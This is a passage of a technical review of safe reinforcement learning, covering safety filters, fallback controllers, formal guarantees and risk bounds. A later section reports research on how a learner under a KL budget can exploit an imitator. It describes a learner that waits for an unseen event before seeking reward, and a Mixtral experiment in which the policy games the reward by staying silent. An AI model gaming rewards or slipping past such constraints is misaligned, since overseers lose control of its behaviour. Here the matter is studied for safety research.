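Formal proofs can also cover machines that move continuously. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the machine with differential equations and the permitted actions with a rule, such as "brake if too close to an obstacle, otherwise do anything". The theorem prover KeYmaera X then proves that any controller that obeys the rule and acts often enough is safe at every moment, including between actions. If the task policy proposes an action that breaks the rule, the method, VSRL, picks a permitted action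 at random instead of switching to a separate fallback. In place of premise 3, VSRL assumes that at least one permitted action always exists.

### Errors in perception

The filter needs the state as input, but a real machine only has sensor readings. VSRL addresses this for a learner that receives camera images. An object detector estimates the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and the proof assumes that each estimate is within a known distance ε of the true position. The filter then allows for the worst position within that distance.

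Suppose the car's position reading may be wrong by up to 1 metre. A car that seems to be at 50 metres may be at 51, so at 22 metres per second the gentlest braking that passes the check rises from 1.35 to about 3.6 metres per second squared. If the error may be up to 2 metres, no action passes, and the filter has to apply the fallback.

The fallback is still safe, because full braking works wherever the car is in the sandbox. A fallback that steers around obstacles would be harder to trust, since it would rely on the same inaccurate positions. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore require their fallback to keep the system in its safe set under all possible disturbances and sensor errors.

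VSRL trains its detector on artificial images, made by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background. It was tested in four simple two-dimensional environments. Without a filter, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, committed between 3,733 and 13,983 safety violations during training. With the filter, it committed none. The reward was about the same in three environments and rose from 529 to 967 in the fourth, a cruise-control task. In one environment, hitting an obstacle scattered new items to collect, which gave the learner more opportunities for reward. The filter prevented these collisions without any change to the reward.

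The proof's weak point is the assumed error bound. A detector that misses an obstacle exceeds any reasonable ε, and nobody has proved that a neural network will find every obstacle in every image. The paper claims only that its constraints account for a kind of noise common in object detectors. Designers who can't guarantee the bound can instead estimate the probability that the detector will exceed it. If that happens in one image in a million and the detector processes ten images per second, the chance of at least one such error in an hour is at most 3.6%.

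*RECREG* includes a version that works from images without a separate detector. It trains a neural network to predict future observations and safety violations, then uses that network to simulate the fallback. In three simulated navigation tasks, adding this filter cut the learner's violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, from 0.188 to 0.021 and from 0.084 to 0.004. It also reduced the return by about a fifth in the first task and by more than half in the other two. The remaining violations are to be expected, since the network's errors have no proven bound.

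### A filter that acts in time and stays fixed

Even a correct filter can't guarantee safety if its answer arrives too late. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, moving at 22 metres per second, and it coasts for one 0.1-second step because the filter misses its deadline. The car leaves the sandbox, and even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres per second. Designers can prevent this by making the fallback the default, so that the car brakes unless the filter has approved another action before the deadline.

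This protects the car, but a slow filter would make it brake all the time. In a timing comparison for a cart that balances a pole, Goodall and Belardinelli report that their check took 1.65 seconds with a 20-step forecast, and an alternative that draws 5,000 random samples took 35.6 seconds. A real pole would fall during the calculation because, unlike a simulation, it can't be paused.

The other half of premise 6 is that training can't change the filter. This is easy to arrange when the task policy controls only the throttle and the brakes, and the filter is a separate program with fixed code. It is harder when the filter's model learns from data, because the task policy influences which data the model receives.

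### How small risks add up

Where the disturbances have no known limit, or the model comes from data, each step may carry a small risk. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million at every step. Over 100,000 steps, which is less than three hours for a filter that acts ten times per second, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

This figure assumes the steps are independent. Without that assumption, designers can use the union bound, which caps the chance of failure at the sum of the step risks, here 10%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of at most one in ten million per step.

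If the system runs forever, no fixed risk per step is small enough, but a risk that shrinks over time can be. *RECREG* gives the example εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), where εₜ is the risk allowed at step t. These risks add up to ε over an unlimited number of steps. With ε = 0.01, the filter may accept a risk of about 0.006 at the first step, but only about six in a billion at the thousandth. The filter may therefore reject an action that it accepted earlier in an identical state.

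### Recovery-based shielding with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli use such a risk budget for systems whose dynamics are initially unknown. The designers supply a linear fallback, a set of states that the system never leaves under that fallback, the range of the disturbances and the variance of the sensor noise. The filter learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function from data and gives each prediction a bell-shaped error estimate, which widens with distance from the data.

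Like model predictive shielding, the filter forecasts one step of the task policy followed by up to N steps of the fallback. Because the forecast is uncertain, it consists of ellipsoids instead of points, each meant to contain the true state with probability 1 − εₜ. The filter passes the action if all the ellipsoids avoid the failure set and the last one lies inside the fallback's set.

The first theorem adapts the induction. After the filter passes an action, the fallback can bring the system back to its set with probability at least 1 − εₜ. If the filter rejects the next action, the fallback carries out a recovery that the filter has already checked, so the rejection adds no new risk. By the union bound, the chance of failure over the whole run is at most ε, the sum of the step risks εₜ. This bound again holds for any task policy.

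A second theorem gives conditions under which the filter can trust its ellipsoids:

- A small change in the state or action leads to a proportionately small change in the next state.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that its prediction errors stay within a fixed multiple of its stated uncertainty.
- The forecasts are close enough to bell curves that any difference is negligible.

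The chance of failure is then at most ε + δ. A shorter run reduces ε if the risk per step stays the same, but it doesn't reduce δ, which is the chance that the model is badly wrong from the start.

The calibration condition also addresses the concern that the task policy might corrupt the filter through the data it collects, because the result that Goodall and Belardinelli cite holds for all sample sizes at once and for every state and action. The result does require the designers to assume that the unknown dynamics are smooth in a precise mathematical sense.

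The third condition looks less well supported. In statistical tests by Goodall and Belardinelli, the forecasts for the pole-balancing cart mostly passed as bell curves, but those for an obstacle-avoidance task failed at every step from 12 to 20. The researchers suggest their sampling method may explain some of the discrepancies. The deviations were small, but a risk of one in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

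The ellipsoids may also be too small. They extend 3.82 standard deviations, which keeps the risk of crossing a single straight boundary at a single forecast step below one in 10,000. But in four dimensions, an ellipsoid of this size contains only about 99.4% of a normal distribution, so with several boundaries and many forecast steps, the real risk could exceed the stated one.

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. By the end of training, the filtered learner's measured safety probability was 100% on every task. The theorem's lower bounds on this probability were 98% for a 200-step episode with the cart and 90% for a 1,000-step episode in which a car climbs out of a valley. These bounds correspond to a risk of one in 10,000 per step, although the caption of the results table gives one in 100,000.

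Failures occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. The algorithm also starts by collecting a batch of random experience, before the filter has a model to use. The experiments therefore support the guarantee for a trained filter, but not throughout learning. Collecting the first data with the fallback would be safer, since the fallback stays in its set whether or not the filter has a good model.

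Safety greatly reduced the return on some tasks. When the cart earned reward for moving as well as balancing, the filtered learner had a return of 30.7. A learner that only limited expected cost had a return of 152, but it failed in 2% of episodes.

The most extreme case was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state dimensions. The fallback could hold the robot upright, but its certified set was so small that the filter intervened at every step. The robot earned all 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. The certificate was also weaker than a proof, because the researchers tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs. If all 256 runs stay inside the set, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

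### *RECREG* and the cost of learning the risks

*RECREG*, which trains its own fallback, deals mainly with systems with a finite number of states. Its safety theorem requires the fallback's probability of failure to be below ε from every starting state, and the step risks to add up to at most ε. If the filter can correctly compute the risk of each proposed action, the executed policy fails with probability at most ε, however long it runs. The fallback doesn't have to be the safest possible, but a safer one lets the filter accept more of the task policy's actions.

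The difficulty is computing the risk of each action, and *RECREG* has three modes for doing this, depending on how much the designers know. In exact mode, they know all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. In model-based mode, the filter estimates the probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs. In model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly, much as Q-learning learns the return.

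In model-based mode, the theorem requires the learner to have tried every action in every state many times. The number of visits needed for each state-action pair grows with |S|(H/ε′)², where |S| is the number of states, H is the length of the forecast and ε′ is the tolerated error. For the cliff grid, with a one-step forecast, an error of one in 10,000 and 99% confidence, the formula in the proof requires billions of visits to each pair. These include the eleven pairs that lead over the edge, so the guarantee would begin only after billions of falls. This is a worst-case calculation, and a filter may work well much sooner, but the theorem can't guarantee the safety of a learner that starts with no knowledge of the dangers.

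The proof for model-free mode similarly requires the learner to keep trying every pair, because otherwise the estimates don't converge. Under these conditions, the task policy also converges to the best policy the filter permits.

The table compares the measured probability of a safe episode with the target on four of the tasks, near the end of training.

| Task | Target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | Q-learning without a filter |
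|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.000 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.368 |
| Colour Bomb V2, third rule | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.000 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 | 0.396 |

Exact mode met the target on three tasks and missed it on media streaming by no more than the margin of error. The learned filters were far safer than no filter, but less dependable than the exact one. The worst result was in MiniPacman, where the model-free version failed in 10.6% of episodes, above the permitted 1%. The model-based version came close to the target there, but its return was 0.063, compared with 0.912 for the model-free version.

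The filter can simply divide its risk budget equally between the steps, but this is usually too cautious, because many steps carry almost no risk and their share goes unused. *RECREG* describes a less wasteful method that deducts only the risk of failing immediately at each step and carries the rest of the budget forward.

Designers can also choose the step risk by trial and error, but they then lose the formal guarantee. The image-based navigation experiments used a risk of 0.01 per step in episodes of 1,000 steps. These risks add up to 10, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the union bound puts no useful limit on the chance that an episode will be unsafe.

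## Whether the learned policy is safe without the filter

The safety proof for a filtered learner covers only the executed policy. It holds for any task policy, so it gives no reason to trust the learned one without the filter. This matters when engineers want to remove the filter after training, perhaps because it needs more computing power or better sensors than the finished machine will have.

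### What a filtered learner doesn't learn

Suppose a Q-learner in the cliff grid starts with all its entries at zero and trains behind a filter that replaces every step over the edge with "up". If the learner records the result of each replacement under "up", the action the player took, rather than the action it proposed, the entry for the fatal action stays at zero. That action ends up looking best, as untried actions do. At the start corner, the learner proposes "right" on every crossing, so the player falls on the first step if the engineers remove the filter.

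Recording the result under the proposed action doesn't help, because the entry for stepping off the cliff then takes on the value of moving up, away from the edge.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the executed action, because otherwise the learner credits outcomes to actions it never took. It also warns that a policy trained this way may come to rely on the filter. One remedy is to penalize the policy according to how much the filter had to correct, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

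### Taking the filter away

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks, which were keeping a pendulum within one radian of upright and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. The docking tasks had a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached. They compared two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and four kinds of filter, with ten random seeds for each setup. They tested each final policy in 100 episodes, both with and without the filter.

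The table shows their results for PPO agents with a filter that simulates the fallback, much like model predictive shielding.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without | Return with filter | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% | 987.8 | 987.6 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% | 987.6 | 987.9 |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% | 2.0 | −22.4 |
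| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% | −33.3 | −23.5 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Success in the docking tasks means arriving slowly enough, so it doesn't directly measure whether the spacecraft kept to its speed limits. The return is more informative because speeding subtracts at least 0.1 points at every step. A crash subtracts one point, once, so an average return of −22 must come mostly from speeding. In two dimensions, the agents evidently relied on the filter to slow them down. In three dimensions, the unpenalised agents had a very low return even with the filter on, which suggests that the filter did not reliably enforce the limits.

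The pendulum agents did not need the filter to stay safe, probably because the task reward already favours staying upright. An agent whose task reward favours unsafe behaviour would have more of that behaviour to unlearn before it could run safely without the filter.

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. Dependence was less common with SAC than with PPO, and less likely when interventions were penalized. Filters that switched to the fallback only at the last moment caused less dependence than filters that made small corrections earlier, perhaps because the agents gathered more varied experience. The agents that performed most consistently without a filter had trained without one and lost points for each violation. They had to break the limits to learn them, which is acceptable only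 in a simulator.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a barrier-function filter and a reward for proposing actions that the filter would accept. They then ran the policy without the filter on a real Unitree G1 robot, since such robots have little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of their own state. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail. This is good evidence that a policy can learn the constraint, but it isn't a proof, because the paper's theorem covers only the filtered motion during training.

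*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) comes closer to proving that the policy is safe without the filter. It alternates between training steps that improve performance and blocks of steps that correct unsafe outputs, and shows that the policy eventually satisfies the constraints on the training states. The real machine will also encounter states outside the training set, so the paper still says that an unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee.

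Dependence on the filter is a problem only if somebody plans to remove it, and other researchers keep it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trains and deploys the task policy behind the same filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this match critical, because the task policy learns to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary overrides. Relying on the filter can also be useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), which aimed to send control commands as rarely as possible, policies trained with a filter needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer commands than policies trained without one.

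### Making interventions expensive

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a bound for the learned policy when it runs without the filter. Their algorithm, SAILR, estimates Q(s, a), the risk of failure if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback. The filter intervenes when the proposed action is riskier than the fallback's action by more than a threshold η.

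After an intervention, the fallback takes over and keeps the real system safe, but SAILR records the episode as if it had ended at that moment with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a real failure gives a reward of 0 from then on, so the learner is penalized most for triggering the filter. Any standard learning algorithm can train on these altered records.

Suppose training produces a policy whose return on the altered records is within ε of the best possible. Each time a policy triggers the filter, it could have gained at least one point by choosing a permitted action instead. A policy this close to the best therefore triggers the filter with probability at most ε. In all other runs, removing the filter changes nothing, so

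P(failure without the filter) ≤ P(failure with the filter) + ε.

Later events count less in these probabilities, just as later rewards count less in the return. The failure probability with the filter exceeds the estimated risk of the fallback by at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ allows for risk estimates that are too low. With γ = 0.99 and σ + η = 0.0001, the difference is at most one percentage point.

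The condition on ε is hard to meet. With γ = 0.99, the return can be as high as 100, so limiting the added risk to 1% means finding a policy within 0.01 points of the best. No theorem guarantees that a neural network trained by PPO gets this close, and engineers can't measure ε without knowing the best return. Raising the penalty to R points reduces the added risk to ε/R. The bound on lost return is (R + 1/(1 − γ)) times the probability that the best policy would trigger the filter, plus ε, so raising R from 1 to 100 only about doubles the first term. However, a larger penalty may make training less stable and so increase ε.

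The proof also requires at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise, a policy might do better by collecting reward on the way to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. Wagener and colleagues saw what looks like this problem with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple filter predicted the height one step ahead and reset the robot if necessary. It prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained with a filter that planned several steps ahead remained safe after it was removed.

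Wendl and colleagues later objected that SAILR's guarantee about the final policy's return depends on interventions stopping during training, and that SAILR gives no formal conditions to ensure this. Their objection concerns reward, but the safety bound has a similar gap because it assumes that training reaches a small ε, meaning that the policy rarely triggers the filter.

### How far a policy can move from the fallback

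Another approach is to drop the filter and start the task policy as a copy of the fallback. The copy is as safe as the fallback until the first update. After that, starting from the fallback no longer guarantees safety, because an update based on experience in one state can change a neural network's actions in many others. A safety proof therefore needs a bound on how much the updates can change the policy.

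One such limit is on the ratio of action probabilities. Let π₀ be the fallback and π the task policy, and require that

π(a | s) ≤ α π₀(a | s) for every state s and action a,

where α is at least 1. The probability of a particular run of T steps is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy takes the action and the probability that the environment responds as it does. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies. The action probabilities differ by a factor of at most α per step, so the whole run is at most αᵀ times as likely under π as under π₀. Adding up all the runs that end in failure gives

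P(failure under π) ≤ αᵀ × P(failure under π₀).

This bound needs no model of the environment and no list of dangerous states, but it is only useful for short runs. With α = 1.1, a run of T = 100 steps and a fallback that fails in one run in a million, the bound is about 1.4%. By step 145, it exceeds 100% and is useless. For a run of 1,000 steps, α would have to be below 1.01 to keep the bound at 1.4%.

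The true risk is often far lower than the bound, but the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the environment. For example, a machine might break only if a policy presses a button 100 times in a row. A fallback that presses it with probability 0.871 at each step breaks the machine in one run in a million. Raising that probability by a tenth, to 0.958, breaks it in 1.4% of runs, which is the most the bound allows. If instead a single wrong press breaks the machine, making wrong presses a tenth more likely raises the risk from 1 in a million to only about 1.1 in a million.

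If the fallback is deterministic, such as "always move up" or "brake fully", the task policy has to copy it exactly, because the fallback gives every other action probability 0 and α times 0 is 0. A nearly deterministic fallback isn't much better. If it takes an action 1% of the time, α = 1.1 lets the task policy take that action at most 1.1% of the time. Designers could loosen this limit by adding random moves to the fallback, but these add risk. In a cell just above the cliff, making 10% of moves random gives a 2.5% chance of falling at that step.

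### SPoRt and the price of the ratio bound

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) turns the ratio bound into a training method. It first estimates the fallback's risk from test runs. If N independent runs all succeed, the risk is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, and a similar formula applies when a few runs fail. As with the tests of the car's brakes, certifying a risk of one in a million takes about three million successes. Here each success is a whole run instead of a single step, so certifying the fallback in the example above would take a lot of testing.

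At each step, SPoRt replaces the task policy's action distribution with the closest one that respects the ratio limit, and samples the action from it. For bell-shaped distributions, the adjusted spread has to be narrower than the fallback's. SPoRt doesn't make the raw task policy safe, so the adjustment has to stay in place after training. SPoRt replaces a filter that needs a model of the environment with one that needs only the fallback's action probabilities.

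Cloete and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. They cut each episode to at most 21 decisions to keep the bound useful. From about 10,000 runs, they certified that the fallback failed in at most 0.9% of episodes. At α = 1.12, this bound was eleven times higher, at 10%, and the robot reached the goal about 2% faster, in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0. The bound reached 100% at about α = 1.25.

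The measured risk hardly changed. Even at α = 100, a policy trained with the adjustment in place needed 12.0 steps, and the estimated upper limit on its failure rate was about 2.5%, based on 1,000 test episodes. A policy trained separately, without accounting for the hazard, needed 11.3 steps at α = 100 but failed much more often, and its average path ran straight through the hazard. At that setting, the first policy was safe because of its training, and the theorem did not guarantee its safety.

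### Certifying a region of network weights

Anisimov and colleagues limit the network's weights instead of its action probabilities. Their method, SafeAdapt, keeps the weights inside the certified box described earlier, which they call a Rashomon set, and needs no filter.

The certificate concerns states where at least one action could lead straight to failure. Suppose such a state has n safe actions, and the network gives them a combined probability above n/(n + 1), which is 75% for three safe actions. The most likely safe action then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the network's top choice must be safe. Interval bound propagation takes a box of possible weights, with a range for each weight, and carries it through the network. This gives a lower limit on the safe actions' combined probability that holds for every network in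 the box. The method then searches for the largest box that keeps this limit above the threshold.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that each of these critical states has a safe action. The second assumption depends on how the designers label actions. In the cliff grid, it's enough to label the steps that go over the edge. For the car, labelling only the actions that hit the wall immediately would leave no safe action in some states where the car is moving fast. The designers would have to label every action that leaves the sandbox, so they would need to know the sandbox first.

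The experiments trained a policy on one small grid and then adapted it to another, with the hazards in different places. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the researchers tested the adapted policies on the original layout:

- After ordinary training on the new layout, the policy chose safely in 88% of the critical states and completed only 10% of its runs without entering a hole.
- Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, gave 94% and 60%.
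- SafeAdapt gave 100% on both measures, as the theorem requires.

All three policies solved the new layout every time. In a second game, which involves collecting apples, SafeAdapt matched ordinary training on the new layout, with a reward of 0.96. In larger versions of Frozen Lake, it stayed safe on the original layout, but at 8 by 8 cells it lost a little performance on the new one.

The guarantee doesn't cover the new layout. If a hole appears where there was solid ice, the policy can walk into it and still satisfy the certificate. SafeAdapt is therefore best suited to a system that must keep its old safe behavior while it learns something new. It also can't ensure that the box contains a policy that is good at the new task.

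### Copying what the network learned into a provable policy

Verifying a neural network after every update takes too long for most training loops. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, verify a simpler policy and use it to protect the network. Their method, REVEL, starts with a hand-built fallback and a proof that the fallback never leaves a certain safe set. It then repeats three steps:

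1. **Lift.** The method trains a neural network to imitate the fallback and places it behind a filter, with the fallback as the backup.
2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network. The safety proof still holds because it depends only on the fallback and the safe set.
3. **Project.** The method fits a new fallback to the behaviour of the improved policy, using only policies it can prove safe.

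The new fallback consists of linear rules, each for a different region of the state space. To make it more accurate, the method splits a region in two and fits a rule to each half, keeping each rule's coefficients within a range where every rule is provably safe. The proof uses abstract interpretation, which calculates an overestimate of the set of states the system could reach. If this overestimate contains no failure state, the policy is safe under every disturbance in the model.

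The network still needs the filter to be safe. Each projection also produces a fallback that includes some of what the network learned, and this fallback is safe without a filter as long as the system starts in the fallback's safe set and the model is correct. Engineers could deploy the fallback alone, although its simple linear rules may only roughly match the network's behaviour.

Anderson and colleagues also bound the average regret of the successive fallbacks. The bound includes a term proportional to how often the filter intervenes, because the learner gets no useful information about its own choices while the fallback is acting. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which isn't generally true of neural networks. On ten control benchmarks, REVEL stayed safe during exploration in many cases where constrained policy optimisation,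 a standard method with an expected-cost budget, did not. It also found better policies than a version that never updated its original fallback.

### Choosing from the trusted policy's better plans

A ratio limit can also apply once to a whole plan. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's version of this idea, the quantilizer. Its example is a program that has to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

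A quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans of ordinary traders. It ranks the plans by expected reward and then picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each plan is therefore either ruled out or 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

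If one trusted plan in a million causes a crash and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 plans. This bound holds even if nobody has defined a crash or thought of the possibility, unlike guarantees that rely on a failure set. However, the program can do no better than the best 1% of what the traders already do. The bound also grows quickly with repeated use. If the program quantilizes separately at each of 100 steps, the factor multiplying the crash probability rises from 100 to 100¹⁰⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything.

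### Why a small KL divergence can mislead

In practice, developers more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

which is zero when the two policies match and infinite if π takes an action that π₀ never takes. Its unit is the nat. The KL divergence averages over actions, so it is a weaker limit than the ratio. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1% costs only about 0.08 nats, and making the disaster certain costs 13.8.

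Some other measures of distance are worse. If the limit is on how much probability may move in total, a learner can move all of that probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the trusted policy never takes that action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that with such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. They consider KL divergence the better choice, but show that it can still fail when the learner stays close to an imitation of the trusted policy instead of the policy itself. This is usual with language models, where the imitation is a model trained to predict human text.

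Suppose a trusted driver never runs a red light, but a program that imitates the driver from limited data runs one 0.5% of the time. The imitation is good, with a divergence of only 0.005 nats from the driver's behaviour. A task policy that copies the imitation has zero divergence from it, but runs one red light in 200 and has infinite divergence from the driver.

The main theorem shows how a learner could exploit this. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Any explanation that fits the data can be extended with the clause "until event E happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, the extended explanation fits the data equally well. It is only slightly longer if E and the reward are easy to describe, so the imitator has to give it some weight. A learner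 can then wait for E and start seeking reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small, even if no person would ever behave that way.

More data rules out events that have already happened, but this hardly helps because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly.

An experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. A copy of the model played a teacher and earned reward when the student, played by the original model, replied in a positive tone. The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. Switching to silence early in the conversation used most of the budget, and staying silent after that used very little. Another language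 model judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a learner using a small budget to settle into a simple behaviour that the imitated people would hardly ever show. But Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, and silence is simple regardless of whether it maximises reward.

Developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reward instead of setting a fixed budget. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

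π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where y is an output and R(y) its reward. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an output about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. The penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on the change, and a strategy that earns enough reward can overwhelm it. Cohen and colleagues had run into this in their own experiment. A fixed penalty stopped mattering once the learner found a good enough strategy, and a larger one prevented it from learning at all, which is why they switched to a budget.

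As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how often the trusted person would take an action. The designers can make that condition as likely to hold as they wish. When it holds, a policy that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within the same budget of the trusted person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks for help. Cohen and colleagues left open how to compute such an imitator for a real system.

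## What a learner loses by never leaving a fixed safe set

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that a learner behind an ideal safety filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. The result depends on the filter allowing every safe action, which requires the designers to know the maximal safe set.

### A theorem with no loss

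Let Ω be the maximal safe set. An action taken from a state in Ω is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω. Every policy has some chance of failing from a state outside Ω, so a policy that is certain never to fail must always choose safe actions.

A perfect filter φ passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Oh and colleagues treat this filter as part of the environment and call the result the filtered decision process. When the task policy proposes action a in state s, the environment responds to φ(s, a) instead, so the next-state probabilities are P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)).

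The theorem assumes that training starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It makes three claims:

- **Safety.** The system stays in Ω throughout training, whatever task policies the algorithm produces.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
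- **Optimality.** If a task policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, the executed policy's return is within ε of the best among all policies that never fail.

The safety claim follows from the induction described earlier. Convergence carries over because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. The proof of optimality uses the Bellman equation, which the best return V must satisfy in every state:

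V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

Without a filter, a learner that must never fail takes this maximum over the safe actions. With the filter, it takes the maximum over all proposals, but the filter turns these into exactly the safe actions. The two equations are therefore the same, and since the equation has only one bounded solution, the best returns are also the same.

In the default cliff grid, Ω contains every cell outside the cliff. The perfect filter replaces only the eleven steps into the cliff, so the best route is still the 13-step one along the edge. A Q-learner can also try every proposal as often as its convergence theorem requires, because proposing a step into the cliff no longer causes a fall.

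The theorem compares the learner only with policies that never fail, though a policy allowed to fail once in a million runs might earn more reward. The convergence claim also requires the learner to keep exploring enough behind the filter, and it includes no estimate of how long learning will take.

The requirement that the filter stay fixed matters in practice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that is updated as data come in. At the first update, after 1,000 episodes, the learner's reward dropped because the new filter in effect changed its environment, but the reward recovered as the policy adapted.

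### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

The car's observations had 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute Ω exactly. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates how safe each state is, then used them to build two filters. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding and requires the fallback to bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps.

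The experiments compared the filtered learners with two baselines, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and SAC with episodes that ended at the first violation. Each method used five random seeds.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, because its network is only an approximation, but fewer than either baseline. In the Goal task, both filtered learners matched SAC's return, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and got the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that this task rewards speed close to a wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes much of its experience on crashes.

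These results are good evidence that filtering need not reduce the return, but they don't show that the filters were perfect. The rollout-based filter rejects any action after which the fallback can't stop the car in time, and some of those actions may be safe. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so the comparison is only with other learners. The violation counts also leave out any violations during the fallback's training, which took two million steps. The researchers compared the task policies after 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in Circle.

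### When the known set is too small

Designers rarely know the maximal safe set. Suppose they know only a smaller sandbox S, and their filter passes an action only if every possible next state is in S. The proof still works with S in place of Ω, but the learner now converges to the best policy that never leaves S. Write V_Ω(s) for the best return from state s among policies that stay in Ω, and V_S(s) for the best among those that stay in S. The loss is

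L(s) = V_Ω(s) − V_S(s).

The loss is never negative, because any policy that stays in S also stays in Ω. *GoSafe* (2021) proves a similar result for a robot learner that can extend its safe set. That learner gets close to the best performance in the region it can safely reach, but that performance is the best overall only if the global optimum lies in that region.

How much a learner loses depends on which states the sandbox leaves out, not just how many. In the cliff grid, suppose the sandbox contains the top two rows and the cells connecting them to the start and the goal. The best route is then only two steps longer, and with γ = 0.99 the loss is 1.74. If the sandbox also leaves out the cell just above the goal, the player can never reach the goal and loses a point at every step. The return falls to −100, and the loss rises to almost 88.

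If the goal were in the top-right corner instead, the learner would lose nothing in either sandbox, since a shortest route fits inside both. Oh and colleagues recommend building the filter once and reusing it for every task in the same environment. Reusing a perfect filter causes no loss on any task, but with a smaller sandbox the loss must be recalculated for each one.

### Why data from inside cannot reveal the loss

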